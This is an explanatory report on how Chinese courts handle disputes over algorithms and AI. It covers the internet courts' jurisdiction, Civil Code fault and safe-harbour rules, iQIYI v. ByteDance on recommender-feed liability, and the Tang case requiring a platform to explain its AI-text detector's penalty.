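# Chinese court rulings on algorithms and accountability for AI

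## The internet courts and the law they apply

Since the late 2010s, Chinese judges have decided a series of disputes about harm that software caused to people or businesses. In one, a recommender system (software that chooses and ranks what each user sees) promoted clips of a television drama that the platform had no licence to show. In others, an AI product imitated a voice actor who had not agreed to it, and a chatbot presented a false answer as fact. The judges had to decide whether the developer, the company running the service or the user was responsible, if anyone was. China has not passed an AI statute, although Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify* that the State Council, the central government, was working on comprehensive legislation in May 2026. Judges therefore rely on general law, above all the Civil Code, which took effect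 in January 2021.

### Three courts for online disputes

China has three internet courts, which specialise in online disputes and hear them largely online. The first opened in Hangzhou in 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in September 2018. The Beijing Internet Court's report on its first year traces its founding to a decision by a reform commission of the Communist Party's Central Committee on 6 July 2018. The court opened nine weeks later, replacing the city's railway transport court. Its stated purposes were to promote the rule of law in cyberspace and to give China more say in international internet governance. Of the 34,263 cases it accepted in its first year, 26,607 concerned copyright, and stock-photo agencies were among the most frequent parties. Claimants filed every case online, judges held 99.1% of hearings online, and hearings lasted 37 minutes on average.

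The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, changed which disputes the internet courts hear in rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a state television report, *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围* (张, 2025), the court reasoned that ordinary courts can handle routine online disputes, which leaves the internet courts free for new and complex ones.

| Internet courts kept | Internet courts gained | Ordinary courts took over |
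|---|---|---|
| Online shopping contracts | Rights in online data | Online copyright |
| Contracts for online services | Personal information and privacy online | Online loans |
| Domain names | Virtual property | Injury from defective goods bought online |
| Public-interest suits by prosecutors | Unfair competition online | Reputation and other traditional online infringement claims |

The list of cases that internet courts hear has no category for AI, so a case reaches them because of its legal claim, whatever technology is involved. Someone in Beijing who complains of a copied AI image or a defamatory chatbot answer would now normally start in a district court. A user who challenges a platform's automated penalty under the service contract still goes to the internet court, as does a person whose face data an app processed without consent. The lawyer Aaron Wininger, who translated the rules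 in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025), notes that the Beijing court had led the way on copyright in AI-generated images, and guesses that the Supreme People's Court may consider that law settled. A provincial-level high court may still assign other types of online case to an internet court with the Supreme People's Court's approval.

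Internet courts are at the lowest of China's four court levels. The losing party can appeal to an intermediate people's court in the same city, or to a specialised court if one handles the subject, and the second judgment is normally final. Very few disputes go higher. In its March 2026 report to the national legislature, the Supreme People's Court, 最高人民法院 (2026), reported receiving 29,154 cases in 2025, compared with 37.5 million for all courts together.

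Figures for AI disputes are patchy. The Beijing court had accepted more than 280,000 cases of all kinds by July 2026. An anniversary article in the newspaper Beijing Daily, 北京日报's *北京互联网法院：涉人工智能案件增速显著，这一例轰动海内外* (2026), describes marked growth in cases involving AI but gives no number. The Guangzhou court closed 712 copyright disputes over AI-generated content in 2025, according to the Guangzhou press report 吴 (2026), *云端司法护航8年*. In the same year it received nearly 600 bulk suits over AI-generated pictures, seven in ten of them brought by commercial enforcement companies. The court responded by refusing claims from those who hoard AI images mainly to sue. Its AI caseload therefore reflects in large part commercial litigation over pictures, and is a weaker measure of how often people seek redress for harm done by an AI system. Since the internet courts no longer hear copyright cases, the Guangzhou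 figure will probably fall even if AI disputes multiply.

### How one ruling influences the next

Chinese judges decide cases by statute and don't have to follow other courts' earlier judgments the way lower courts in England or the United States must. Earlier rulings still carry weight, and how much depends on who has endorsed them.

The most binding instrument is the judicial interpretation, a set of rules on how to apply a statute, which all courts treat as law. The Supreme People's Court issued 15 in 2025. It also issued 20 guiding cases, which are decided cases it selects for lower courts to consult when the facts are similar. *China’s Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights*, by the law firm CMS, describes six from August 2025 as the first on the protection of data rights. Courts also publicise decided cases, called typical cases, as models that guide other judges but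 do not bind them. The Supreme People's Court published 641 typical cases in 2025, in 101 batches.

Any court can promote its own cases as examples, so it matters which court chose them. The Beijing Internet Court published eight typical cases on AI in September 2025, and China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* cautions that this court selected them, not the Supreme People's Court. In 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court similarly called one of its own judgments an "exemplary case" for future rulings. That judgment was against a company that had dismissed a worker on the ground that AI could replace him.

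Since 2023 the Supreme People's Court has also been building the People's Court Case Database. It contains the guiding cases and others that the court has vetted as models for similar disputes, more than 5,300 in all. Eight of them are Guangzhou Internet Court cases on data and algorithms. A lawyer with a comparable dispute can cite such a case to the judge, who may adopt its reasoning but must base the judgment on statute.

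Few disputes reach the Supreme People's Court, so it guides lower courts mostly through written documents. One is its 24-article Opinion on AI disputes of 7 September 2026 (the 2026 Opinion), which is less binding than a judicial interpretation. The courts also influence regulators. The Guangzhou court sends agencies written recommendations on matters such as labelling AI-generated content and, by its own count, the agencies have accepted all of them. Beijing judges help to draft rules on data, personal information and AI, according to *以“首善担当”回应“国之大者”* (2026) in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报.

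Chinese courts state their policy aims openly. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinion (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026) commits judges to supporting innovation and maintaining a safety baseline, under a general principle of putting people first. Zhu Ge, a presiding judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told Beijing Daily that the courts neither create special rules for AI nor put technical shackles on it. Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the same court, has put more emphasis on supervision. In Cao's *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion* (2025), he urged courts to share what they learn from AI cases with internet, police and market regulators. Supporting innovation and maintaining safety are harder to reconcile in a lawsuit than in a speech, because each extra precaution a court demands costs the developer money.

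The courts do not make this policy alone. According to *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress*, a post on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, the Supreme People's Court probably coordinated the drafting of its AI policy document with other state bodies. The state's 2026 plan for intellectual property lists the court alongside the Party's cyberspace commission in an item on rules for AI. A ruling that a Chinese court chooses to publicise is therefore evidence of official policy as well as of the law.

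### The Civil Code rules

Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, a person who through fault infringes another's rights and causes damage must pay for it. Under this rule, known as fault liability, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the claimant normally has to prove that failure, the harm and the causal link between them. A company fails to take reasonable care if, for example, it learns that its image tool returns strangers' private photographs and leaves it running. The precautions a court expects from a party in the defendant's position are its duty of care, and most of the argument in AI cases is about how far that duty goes.

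The same article allows for presumed fault where a statute provides for it, meaning that the defendant is taken to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. The Personal Information Protection Law provides for this when organisations handle personal data. If customers' addresses leak from a shopping app, for example, the operator has to show that it guarded them properly. The internet courts now hear disputes over personal information, so they should apply this rule, which is easier for claimants, more often than before. Chinese courts closed only 915 such cases in 2025, though that was 65% more than the year before.

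Article 1195 deals with companies whose users do the infringing. The injured person sends the company a notice with preliminary evidence of the infringement and proof of identity. The company must forward the notice to the user and take "necessary measures", such as deleting the post or cutting the link, and what is necessary varies with the evidence and the type of service. If it acts promptly it escapes liability, an arrangement that lawyers call the safe harbour. If it delays, it shares liability with the user for whatever additional harm the delay caused. The user can answer with a counter-statement, and a person who sends a mistaken notice must pay for the damage it does. *Example: a forum operator ignores a well-documented complaint about a false accusation for a month, and owes compensation for the harm of that month.*

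Article 1197, the red-flag rule, removes this protection from a company that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing. The company shares liability for the harm with the user, even if it received no notice. The rule would apply, for example, to a video site whose home page features a film that a private user uploaded and that is still showing in cinemas. The words "should have known" are important because a claimant can seldom prove what a company's staff knew and can more easily show what was in plain view.

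Legislators wrote these two articles for services that host what other people post. They fit chatbots badly, because a chatbot has no uploading user whose post the company could take down, and it may repeat the same falsehood in new words to the next person who asks. Courts have had to either work out what a "necessary measure" is for such a system or apply ordinary fault liability under Article 1165.

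Product liability under Article 1202 is no-fault liability, which common-law writers call strict liability. The producer of a defective product must pay for the damage the defect causes, however careful it was. *Example: a kettle's handle melts and scalds the buyer, and the producer pays even though it inspected every kettle.* The buyer still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, and may sue either the producer or the seller. The Product Quality Law gives the producer a few defences, including that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. An AI developer's liability therefore depends a good deal on whether a court treats its system as a product or a service.

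Under the 2026 Opinion, liability for AI still requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI law at Tsinghua University, defended this rule on state television, arguing that a company that did nothing wrong pays nothing, so the fear of lawsuits should not stifle development (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026). To prove fault, however, claimants have to show what went wrong inside a system that only the defendant can inspect. Guangzhou's judges list opaque algorithms among their main problems of proof, and in August 2026 the city's courts began to use a shared technical centre that helps them audit algorithms and identify AI-generated material.

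### Civil suits and administrative penalties

The rules above all belong to civil law, under which a court acts only when one private party sues another. A defendant who loses may have to pay the claimant, apologise, or restore or remove something. Administrative penalties come from regulators. For algorithms, the main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the algorithm registry, a filing system for certain providers. A regulator can open an investigation without a complaint from a victim, and it can warn a company, order changes, suspend a service or impose a fine, which goes to the state.

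A company that objects to a penalty can sue the agency, which then has to prove in court that its decision was lawful. The internet courts hear such challenges in their cities if they concern the supervision of online data, personal information or online information services and would otherwise have gone to a basic-level court. The same conduct can also lead to both a fine and a compensation claim. Civil suits are far more common than administrative ones. *前三季度人民法院受理各类案件3271.25万件* (孙, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, counts 20.9 million civil and commercial cases and 632,400 administrative cases in the first nine months of 2026. Public-interest suits fall between the two, since a state prosecutor brings them but the defendant in a civil case can be a private company.

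### What outsiders can read

Chinese courts closed 36.2 million cases in 2025 and put 10.98 million judgments online, or about three for every ten cases. That ratio understates the share of judgments they publish, because more than 10 million of the closed cases were proceedings to enforce earlier decisions, and many lawsuits end in a settlement or withdrawal with no judgment on the merits to publish. Without the enforcement cases, the ratio is still only a little over four in ten.

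Several of the AI rulings that lawyers discuss most are public mainly as the court's own summaries. *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), from the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院), presents eight cases this way. The first, "Li Moumou v. Liu Moumou" (*moumou* means roughly "so-and-so"), gives a short account of the facts, then the result and the court's reasons. Companies appear as "a certain technology company". Journalists and lawyers often work out who the parties were, so a single case can circulate under several names.

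A summary of a ruling keeps the reasoning that the court wants others to learn from, and it may leave out facts that weigh against that reasoning. An extreme example is the Supreme People's Court's report of March 2026, which has only one sentence on a lawsuit over an error by a generative AI service. The court that heard the case found no infringement because the developer had taken due care and the claimant had suffered no actual damage. The sentence does not name the parties or the court, or describe the error.

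The larger problem is that courts choose which cases to publicise, and they favour those that make a point well. Suits that settle or fail for lack of evidence seldom make good models. The publicised cases are useful for learning how judges reason about AI when they expect an audience, but they don't show how often claimants win or what happens in ordinary disputes that courts don't write up.

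## iQIYI v. ByteDance: does recommending content make a platform responsible for it?

The most discussed Chinese ruling on a recommender system came from an ordinary court, the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, in December 2021. iQIYI, a subscription video service comparable to Netflix, had sued ByteDance, which owns Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Toutiao, a news app that shows each user a personalised feed. The court held ByteDance liable for clips that users had uploaded to Toutiao and that its feed had spread. It reasoned that a platform that recommends content owes a higher duty of care than one that only stores it. Lawyers have quoted the judgment at length, so its reasoning is easier to follow than that of many AI cases.

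### The clips and the warnings

*Story of Yanxi Palace* is a 70-episode drama about intrigue among the concubines of a Qing emperor. iQIYI co-produced it and claimed the exclusive right to show it online. iQIYI (2018) reported that by the end of August 2018, viewers had streamed it more than 15 billion times and it had been the most watched online drama in China for 39 days running. While it was on, Toutiao users uploaded clips from the episodes without permission, and the feed recommended many of them to other people. *The Query on the Pre-Monitoring Obligation of Short Video Platforms* (Liu, 2024) cites iQIYI's figure of nearly 100 million total plays for the clips.

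iQIYI wrote to ByteDance repeatedly. Its letters, which included an advance warning and a lawyer's letter, did not list the web addresses of the offending clips. ByteDance later told the court that it had brought in copyright controls, but large numbers of infringing clips kept appearing after the date it gave, and it was slow to deal with suspect ones. iQIYI sued for 30 million yuan (US$4.4 million), as Dai and Yang, in *China’s iQiyi seeks US$4.4 million in damages for unlicensed streaming*, reported in 2018.

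ByteDance argued that users had cut and uploaded every clip, that it only provided storage space, and that it had taken reasonable care. The court disagreed and awarded iQIYI 1.5 million yuan for its losses and 500,000 yuan for the costs of the lawsuit. The total of 2 million yuan was about a fifteenth of what iQIYI had asked for.

### Why ByteDance should have known

The court held that ByteDance had not directly infringed the copyright. The right at issue covers making a work available online, which the users had done by uploading the clips. Li Hongjiang and Qiao Yuda, of the law firm Guantao, quote this part of the judgment in *论“算法推荐”视阈下的互联网平台注意义务*. The court found that ByteDance took no part in the uploading and that nothing showed it shared a plan with the users. The users decided to upload the clips, and ByteDance separately decided to recommend them. That left contributory infringement,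 for which ByteDance would be liable only if it was at fault. Li and Qiao point out that a platform could infringe directly if it had signed the uploader as a professional contributor, because the contract would be evidence of a common plan.

Fault depended on whether ByteDance knew or should have known what its users were doing. The court held that letters without web addresses had given ByteDance the information it needed, even though they did not meet the formal requirements for a notice. It also considered the fame of the drama, the way the algorithm pushed content, the high play counts of the clips and the feedback from users. Together these gave ByteDance "sufficient conditions, capabilities, and reasonable grounds" to know of infringement on a large scale.

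A Chinese commentary on the case, which the Washington research institute CSIS published in translation, explains that finding a company "should have known" means it neglected a duty to find out, not that it secretly knew. A higher duty of care, which requires more checking, therefore makes such a finding more likely.

### What counted as "necessary" measures

A platform that should have known of an infringement can still escape liability if it took the necessary measures. The Haidian court asked three questions about ByteDance's measures:

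- Did the company actually delete, block or disconnect the infringing material, in a way suited to its service and to how its users were infringing?
- Did those steps in practice stop and prevent obvious infringement?
- Given the company's technical level and the norms of the industry, what steps were feasible and reasonable?

ByteDance failed mainly on the second question. It had controls and deleted clips, but clips of the same famous drama kept appearing in large numbers. Removing each reported clip while identical ones keep spreading would be a reasonable defence if courts looked only at deletion, but it is a much weaker one when they look at results.

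In the passage that Liu quotes, the court said that it "should not and cannot" dictate measures, and that ByteDance should choose its own and prove their effect in each case. This leaves the engineering to the people who understand the system, but a platform cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough. On Liu's reading, the court will be cautious about imposing the higher duty if a platform can prove that prevention would be too expensive.

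### The higher duty of care

The judgment centres on ByteDance's business model, in which Toutiao both stored the clips and recommended them. The court found that the clips spread so widely because users uploaded them and Toutiao provided both services. According to Sun and Qiu's *iQiyi v Douyin*, the court concluded that the platform should take more care over its users' infringement because recommending content brought it more traffic and a stronger competitive advantage. The court also relied on the risk that recommending an unlawful clip worsens the damage by spreading it to more people, faster.

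The platform's control over recommendations is a further reason to hold it responsible. Users agree to receive recommendations, but according to the CSIS commentary, the platform decides how, when and how often to push content to them. The commentary compares this with data protection law, where the party that controls the processing of data is mainly responsible for it.

Scholars disagree about how far a platform's duty should rest on its control over content. Chu Meng argues in *算法推荐平台版权注意义务* (2024) that recommendation increases a platform's share in causing the damage, because the feed shapes the environment in which people come across content. In Chu's view, it does not greatly increase the platform's power to prevent infringement. Chu therefore supports a higher duty, but one that applies more to how the algorithm works than to individual items of content. A platform's defence that it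 had no means of spotting the clips is weaker if the duty rests on causation than if it rests on control, because the feed multiplied the audience whether or not anyone could have recognised the clips.

### A ranking system that cannot see the clips

The most serious objection to the judgment is technical. Toutiao used collaborative filtering, which recommends videos by comparing users. As Li and Qiao describe it, the system first records that user A liked items 1 and 2. It then finds users B and C, who liked the same items and also liked items 3 and 4, and shows items 3 and 4 to A. The software never checks whether item 3 is a home video or a scene from a television drama, and no employee picks it.

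The court replied that ByteDance had choices even if its software could not identify the content of a clip. The company decided which content was eligible for recommendation and how the ranking worked. It could also send clips that were already circulating for a second review, before they spread widely or for long. For example, a platform could send every clip that passes 100,000 plays to a human reviewer, who would immediately recognise the most watched drama of the summer. The play count is enough to trigger the check, so the software does not need to identify the clip. The court's reply is convincing for famous works, which a reviewer can spot easily, but much less so for obscure ones.

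A second objection concerns the word "recommend". A 2012 judicial interpretation by the Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider whether a platform "actively" recommended the infringing work. A platform that promotes a popular film or series through charts, indexes or written introductions can be taken to have known about the infringement. Some lawyers argue that these rules describe human editors, who choose one list for the whole public, while a feed gives each person something different and adapts to their behaviour and changing tastes. On this view, which the copyright scholar Xiong Qi argued in 2020, the user makes the choice and the platform only carries it out.

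Others answer that the algorithm reflects the aims of the people who write it. To recommend accurately, a platform must also sort uploads into types such as drama, sport or news and label them, which is a kind of editing. Supporters of this view compare a feed to a manufactured product, whose designer is responsible for design flaws. *Rules for Determining Copyright Infringement of Algorithm Recommendation on Network Service Platforms* calls platforms "pseudo-neutral" and treats algorithmic ranking as active recommendation under the 2012 rules.

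Each side is partly right because feeds work differently. A system that only matches users with similar tastes is closer to Xiong's description. A platform that gives more weight to popular or paid content is making a commercial choice about what people see, even if software applies that choice.

### Higher care without a duty to screen everything

The judgment does not require platforms to check every upload before it appears. Under guidelines from the Beijing High People's Court, storage and search services generally have no duty to review content in advance, and Liu argues that a higher duty of care is compatible with this rule. The higher duty requires a platform to watch more closely and react faster at every stage, whereas a general duty to filter would make failing to screen a fault in itself.

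If a platform must prevent repeated uploads of clips from a well-known series, and automatic matching is the only affordable way to do it, the duty of care in effect becomes a duty to filter for that series. YouTube already compares uploads with a database of registered works, and Baidu's document-sharing service has checked for pirated texts since 2011. The intellectual property scholar Wu Handong would require filtering only of platforms that use recommendation algorithms, and only when copyright owners supply a database to compare against. Li and Qiao would limit the requirement to cases such as works on official warning lists, works whose owners have sent repeated warnings, and works that attract exceptional public attention.

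The main drawback of a strict rule is over-removal. Some of the Yanxi Palace clips condensed whole episodes, letting viewers follow the plot without paying iQIYI. Others showed only part of the picture, which the CSIS commentary considers reasonable use to some extent. Matching software cannot easily distinguish the two, and a platform that fears lawsuits has a strong reason to remove both from its feed. Liu adds that large companies can afford good filters while small ones cannot, so a strict rule could protect companies like ByteDance from new competitors. Yang Yingying, a legal scholar at Wuhan University, takes a middle position in *算法推荐服务提供者注意义务扩张的合理边界* (2024), arguing that "necessary measures" should include prevention as well as repair, but that courts should be wary of extending the duty too far.

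### Later rulings pull in both directions

An earlier decision shows how much the reasoning changed once courts considered recommendation. In 2018 the Beijing Internet Court heard a case in which ByteDance's own app, Douyin, was the claimant. It sued the search company Baidu over a 13-second video commemorating the Wenchuan earthquake. Douyin's operator first complained by email but could not show that the message had arrived. It later sent a paper notice, and Baidu's platform then deleted the video.

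The summary in the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* treats the defendant only as a storage provider. According to the summary, the complaint that ignored the defendant's published contact details was not a valid notice, and the defendant was not at fault because it deleted the video after receiving a valid one. Even so, the presiding judge, Zhang Wen, said that the defendant should perform its duties "more actively and effectively" (TechNode, 2018). Three years later, iQIYI's letters, though defective, helped it win in Haidian. The drama was far better known than the earthquake video, and the recommendation feed was now at issue.

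Several courts then ruled against short-video platforms. Sun and Qiu, practising lawyers who favour strong duties for platforms, report that iQIYI won more than 10 million yuan in a series of suits against Douyin. By their account, Douyin had often gone beyond recommending videos in a feed and had set up ranking lists and topic pages that grouped infringing videos, which closely fits the 2012 rules on charts and indexes. iQIYI did not sue the uploaders because there were too many of them. It ended the dispute by signing a cooperation agreement with Douyin on 19 July 2022.

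Tencent, which owns a rival video service, won a far larger sum on 26 October 2022, when the Xi'an Intermediate People's Court ordered Douyin to pay it more than 32.4 million yuan over clips of the series *Candle in the Tomb: The Worm Valley*. Douyin had argued that it could not vet everything its users posted. According to *TikTok Owner Loses China's Largest USD4.4 Million Video IP Case to Tencent* (Shi, 2022), the court answered that Douyin had a duty to manage its content and had not effectively contained the clips' spread. Douyin said it would appeal.

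The Xi'an award was 2 million yuan per episode. The Haidian court awarded 1.5 million yuan for 70 episodes, or about 21,000 yuan each, close to the roughly 20,000 per episode that iQIYI won from the video platform Kuaishou in August 2022. A platform could treat 21,000 yuan an episode as a minor running cost, but not 2 million. The size of the award may therefore affect how much a company spends on prevention more than the wording of the duty does.

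The Beijing Intellectual Property Court, which hears copyright appeals from the city's district courts, took a narrower view on 19 December 2024 in a dispute over the documentary *The General History of China in Museums*. Lyu and Yang, in *Study on Copyright Infringement Liability of Short Video Platforms*, report that the platform used collaborative filtering and had set no special rules to promote the film. The court held that personalised suggestions based on a user's behaviour differ from "active" recommendation under the 2012 rules. It also held that the platform did not know the videos it suggested were infringing.

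The platform still lost on one point, because a single user had repeatedly uploaded infringing videos and the platform's response was not proportionate to its power to distribute them. It was not at fault for the other videos, which it had removed promptly.

The results of the two Beijing judgments are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. ByteDance had received warnings about the country's most popular drama and reacted slowly, whereas the documentary platform mostly acted in time. Both platforms were liable where an obvious pattern of infringement continued. The judgments differ on whether using a recommendation algorithm raises the duty of care by itself. The Haidian court said it does, while Lyu and Yang read the 2024 judgment as rejecting that view. Neither ruling binds other courts, so platforms cannot yet know which approach a court will take.

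### Who has to prove what the algorithm did

iQIYI succeeded without opening ByteDance's software. It could rely on evidence that was visible from outside, such as its own letters, the fame of the series, the play counts and the clips that appeared after ByteDance said it had acted. The "should have known" standard makes this possible because it asks what a careful company would have noticed. A claimant whose work is less famous, or whose complaint concerns one item in a feed, has much less of this evidence.

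In a Shanghai case, the owner of an animated film sued for 500,000 yuan under the rules on unfair competition because a game was using elements of the film in its advertising. A platform had featured the game in its "Game-Curated Selection" section, which an algorithm filled. The court ordered the game's developers to pay 60,000 yuan and dismissed the claim against the platform.

The Shanghai High People's Court later publicised the judgment as a typical case. Huang (2025), in *Judicial Approaches of Shanghai Courts in Platform-Related Disputes*, lists it under the burden of proof for algorithmic recommendations, but the short summary does not identify the trial court or which side had to prove what. The film's owner may have had to prove that the platform knew of the copying or had picked the game itself, and failed. Alternatively, the platform may have had to prove that software made the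 selection without an editor, and succeeded. Putting the burden on the platform would be fairer to claimants, because only the platform has the records, and would also reward companies that keep good logs of how their systems choose.

The result contrasts with the 2012 copyright rules, under which featuring a popular film on a list can be enough to show that a platform should have known about infringement. Those rules cover the online distribution of works, while the Shanghai dispute was about free-riding on a film's popularity. Whether a platform is responsible for its recommendations may therefore depend on the legal claim as well as the technology.

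Lyu and Yang propose shifting more of the burden of proof to platforms, which would have to give the court a report on how their algorithm makes decisions. The court would presume fault if the report contradicted itself or avoided key issues. Courts can presume fault only where a statute allows it, so this rule would probably require legislation. The Haidian court already moved a little in this direction, since it expected the platform to prove that its measures worked or that better ones would have cost too much.

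### Recommendations in the internet courts

The internet courts have publicised little on liability for recommended content. The Beijing Internet Court's collection of typical cases from its first five years includes ten on data and algorithms, but none of their titles concerns such liability. Its copyright list includes a case about a dubbing app. According to its heading, a short-video service's business model affects whether the service is at fault, a principle close to the Haidian court's.

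The Beijing Internet Court has ruled on a different aspect of recommendation, the use of personal data. In July 2020 it decided a complaint about Douyin's "people you may know" feature, which suggested contacts to users. OECD's *Beijing Court Rules TikTok/Douyin Infringed User Personal Information Rights* (2020) records that the company had collected and processed personal data without proper consent. The court held that this infringed the claimant's rights in personal information but did not invade their privacy. It ordered Douyin to delete the data and pay 5,231 yuan, according to IAPP's *Beijing Internet Court rules against social media sites in user data cases*. The sum is trivial for ByteDance, but deletion orders could matter more if many users obtained them.

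Under the 2025 jurisdiction rules, a new case like iQIYI's would still go to a court such as Haidian's, and one like the Douyin user's would go to the internet court.

### Harms that these cases do not reach

Nearly all of these claimants were companies protecting a film, a series or a market position. None of the rulings compensates a person for addiction or for the psychological effects of what a feed kept showing them. Regulators have taken up such concerns. Li (2024) reported in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* that the CAC announced a campaign in November 2024 to protect children and the elderly and to combat "information cocoons", in which a feed narrows what people see.

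The reasoning in iQIYI v. ByteDance would be hard to extend to these harms. The red-flag rule covers personal rights as well as copyright, so someone whose feed keeps showing them defamatory posts about themselves could rely on it. In an addiction claim, however, the videos may all be lawful and the uploaders may have done nothing wrong, in which case the platform can't be held liable for their conduct. The claimant would have to sue under ordinary fault liability and prove both that the company's own ranking choices fell short of reasonable care and that the feed caused their illness. Proving that cause is much harder than counting how often people played a clip.

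## Tang v. a content platform: must a company explain what its algorithm decided?

iQIYI proved its case with evidence that anyone could see, such as play counts and its own letters. A user whom a platform punishes automatically has much less to work with, because the platform holds the records of what its software did. The Beijing Internet Court faced this problem in Tang v. a technology company, a dispute over a short post about casual jobs and driving lessons. It held that a platform breaks its contract if it penalises a post as unlabelled AI text and cannot reasonably explain how it reached that conclusion.

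The judgment is public only in the court's summaries, which don't name the platform. The court published the first in September 2025, among its eight typical cases on AI, and a shorter one, 北京互联网法院's *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026), in November 2026. The first gives more detail about the evidence, and the second sets out the platform's argument about secrecy.

### The post and the penalty

Tang posted an answer of just over 200 Chinese characters, advising readers that casual work earns little but opens up a new way of seeing things. Tang also advised anyone who wanted to drive to take lessons during their least busy holiday, because a job leaves no long stretches of free time. The platform required users to label AI-generated content, and its detector classified the answer as containing unlabeled AI text. The platform hid the answer and barred Tang from posting for a day.

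Tang appealed to the platform without success and then sued for breach of contract, saying that no AI was involved. The platform told the court that its software had identified the text as AI-generated and that a human check had confirmed the result. It declined to explain the method, saying that this involved technical secrets and the logic of its algorithm.

### Who had to prove what

The court first confirmed that the platform may police AI content. The platform's announcement about labels formed part of its agreement with users, and users who post AI text should say so. National labelling rules also allow platforms to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content or remove it, according to 京报网's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026). Tang could therefore object only to the result of the check.

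The court next considered who had to prove where the text came from. It said a user should normally offer some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts, original files or source data. It did not expect this of Tang, because people who write off-the-cuff answers have no drafts to show. Instead, it expected the platform to supply evidence or a reasonable explanation, because the platform ran the detector and decided what its output meant.

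According to the court's September 2025 summary, the platform produced its filing in the algorithm registry, but the court could not establish any connection between the filing and the disputed decision. The platform also relied on its human reviewers, whose standard required very obvious signs of human emotion. Practical advice about when to learn to drive would probably fail that standard even if a person wrote it. The court found that the standard had no scientific basis and little persuasive force.

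The court concluded that the platform had penalised Tang without a factual basis. It ordered the platform to restore the answer and delete the record of the violation. It awarded no money and no separate remedy for the day Tang was silenced, presumably because that day had long passed. The platform appealed but later withdrew, so the judgment stands.

Tang won because the platform could not support its accusation. Neither summary records a finding that Tang wrote the text unaided. The effect of the ruling is close to the presumption of fault that Lyu and Yang propose for copyright cases, but it needs no new legislation. In a contract dispute, the platform alleges that the user broke the terms, so a court can require it to prove this under ordinary rules.

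### How far the ruling reaches

In 2025 the court described the duty to explain as applying only to text composed on the spot. It dropped that limit in its 2026 summary. Under the summary, a platform that uses an algorithm to identify and act against AI content should explain, in terms a user can understand, how the algorithm works and what the user can do about a mistake. The platform may not refuse merely by citing trade secrets.

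The difference matters for longer writing, because under the 2025 version the author of a 5,000-character essay might have to produce drafts before the platform had to explain anything. Drafts are weak evidence, since a chatbot can write a rough version as easily as a polished one. The court's remarks in November 2026 put more of the burden on platforms. Zhao Changxin, the court's vice-president, said the platform writes the rules, imposes the penalty and holds all the information, so it must prove that a penalty is lawful and reasonable.

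The ruling carries less weight than two of the AI cases published with it, which the Supreme People's Court had also designated as typical, according to China IP Law Update. Tang still got further than a user might in the United States, where a federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* that Section 230, which shields platforms from many lawsuits, barred claims over an account suspension allegedly chosen by AI (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

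### Ten thousand disputes over penalties

The court presented the case again at a press conference on 10 November 2026 about what it calls platform-governance disputes, in which a user or merchant challenges a penalty under a platform's rules. It had accepted 10,547 of them since it opened in 2018, which is 29.4% of its 35,869 disputes over online service contracts. It accepted 311 in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026 (费, 2026, *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章*). The remaining 357 came before 2024.

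These figures cover all penalties, whether imposed by a person or a program. Online shopping accounts for 60.6% of the disputes and livestreaming for 36.1%. Many concern familiar misconduct such as false advertising, fake orders and faulty goods. According to 刁 (2026), in *算法自动处罚、AI审核甩锅*, the court named automated detection, new types of penalty and stricter regulation among the sources of conflict.

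Lawsuits have also increased because paid agents find penalised merchants and run their appeals and lawsuits for them. Some of these agents fabricate evidence. In one case, a trading company challenged a penalty for inflated prices with 70 false electronic invoices that it had paid someone to issue. It had never bought the goods it was selling. The court dismissed the claim and fined the company's legal representative. The rise in lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how often algorithms make mistakes, and the figures do not show how many claimants win.

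### Penalties that the court upheld

The Beijing Internet Court has also publicised several cases in which platforms successfully defended automated decisions. In one, a dating site's software flagged a user named Li, who worked at a financial company, for suspected "pig-butchering", a fraud in which someone wins a victim's trust online and then talks them into a fake investment. Li's chats repeatedly included words such as "finance" and "fund" and invitations to connect on WeChat. The system blocked his account and warned other users not to send him money, and some of his friends thought he was a swindler.

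Li phoned customer service. The site checked his account by hand, unblocked it and removed the warning within the time it had promised. He sued for damage to his reputation, asking for a public apology and 20,000 yuan, and lost. The court accepted that the software's assessment of him was wrong, but held that the site was not at fault because preventing fraud was a legitimate purpose, the rules treated all users alike, and the site had corrected its mistake promptly. The court based its finding of equal treatment partly on the algorithm's logic, which the site had disclosed.

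In another case, a game company permanently banned a player named Ma for using a script, a program that plays the game automatically, and refused to refund the account balance. The company's data showed that Ma's character had played without a break for several days and moved in patterns typical of automated play. The court found that no ordinary person could play like that, and that the contract clearly provided for a ban without a refund.

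A short-video platform likewise won against a user named Zheng, whom it had banned permanently for his behaviour around videos of children. Zheng said he simply liked dance videos and the platform's own system had recommended them all. The court relied on the many suggestive comments he had posted under the videos. An algorithm had flagged his account, a person had reviewed it, and the platform had already penalised him three times. In its May 2026 summary of the case, the court drew a general rule that judges should support platforms that combine detection software with reasonable review and graduated penalties.

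### Merchants' fines and frozen money

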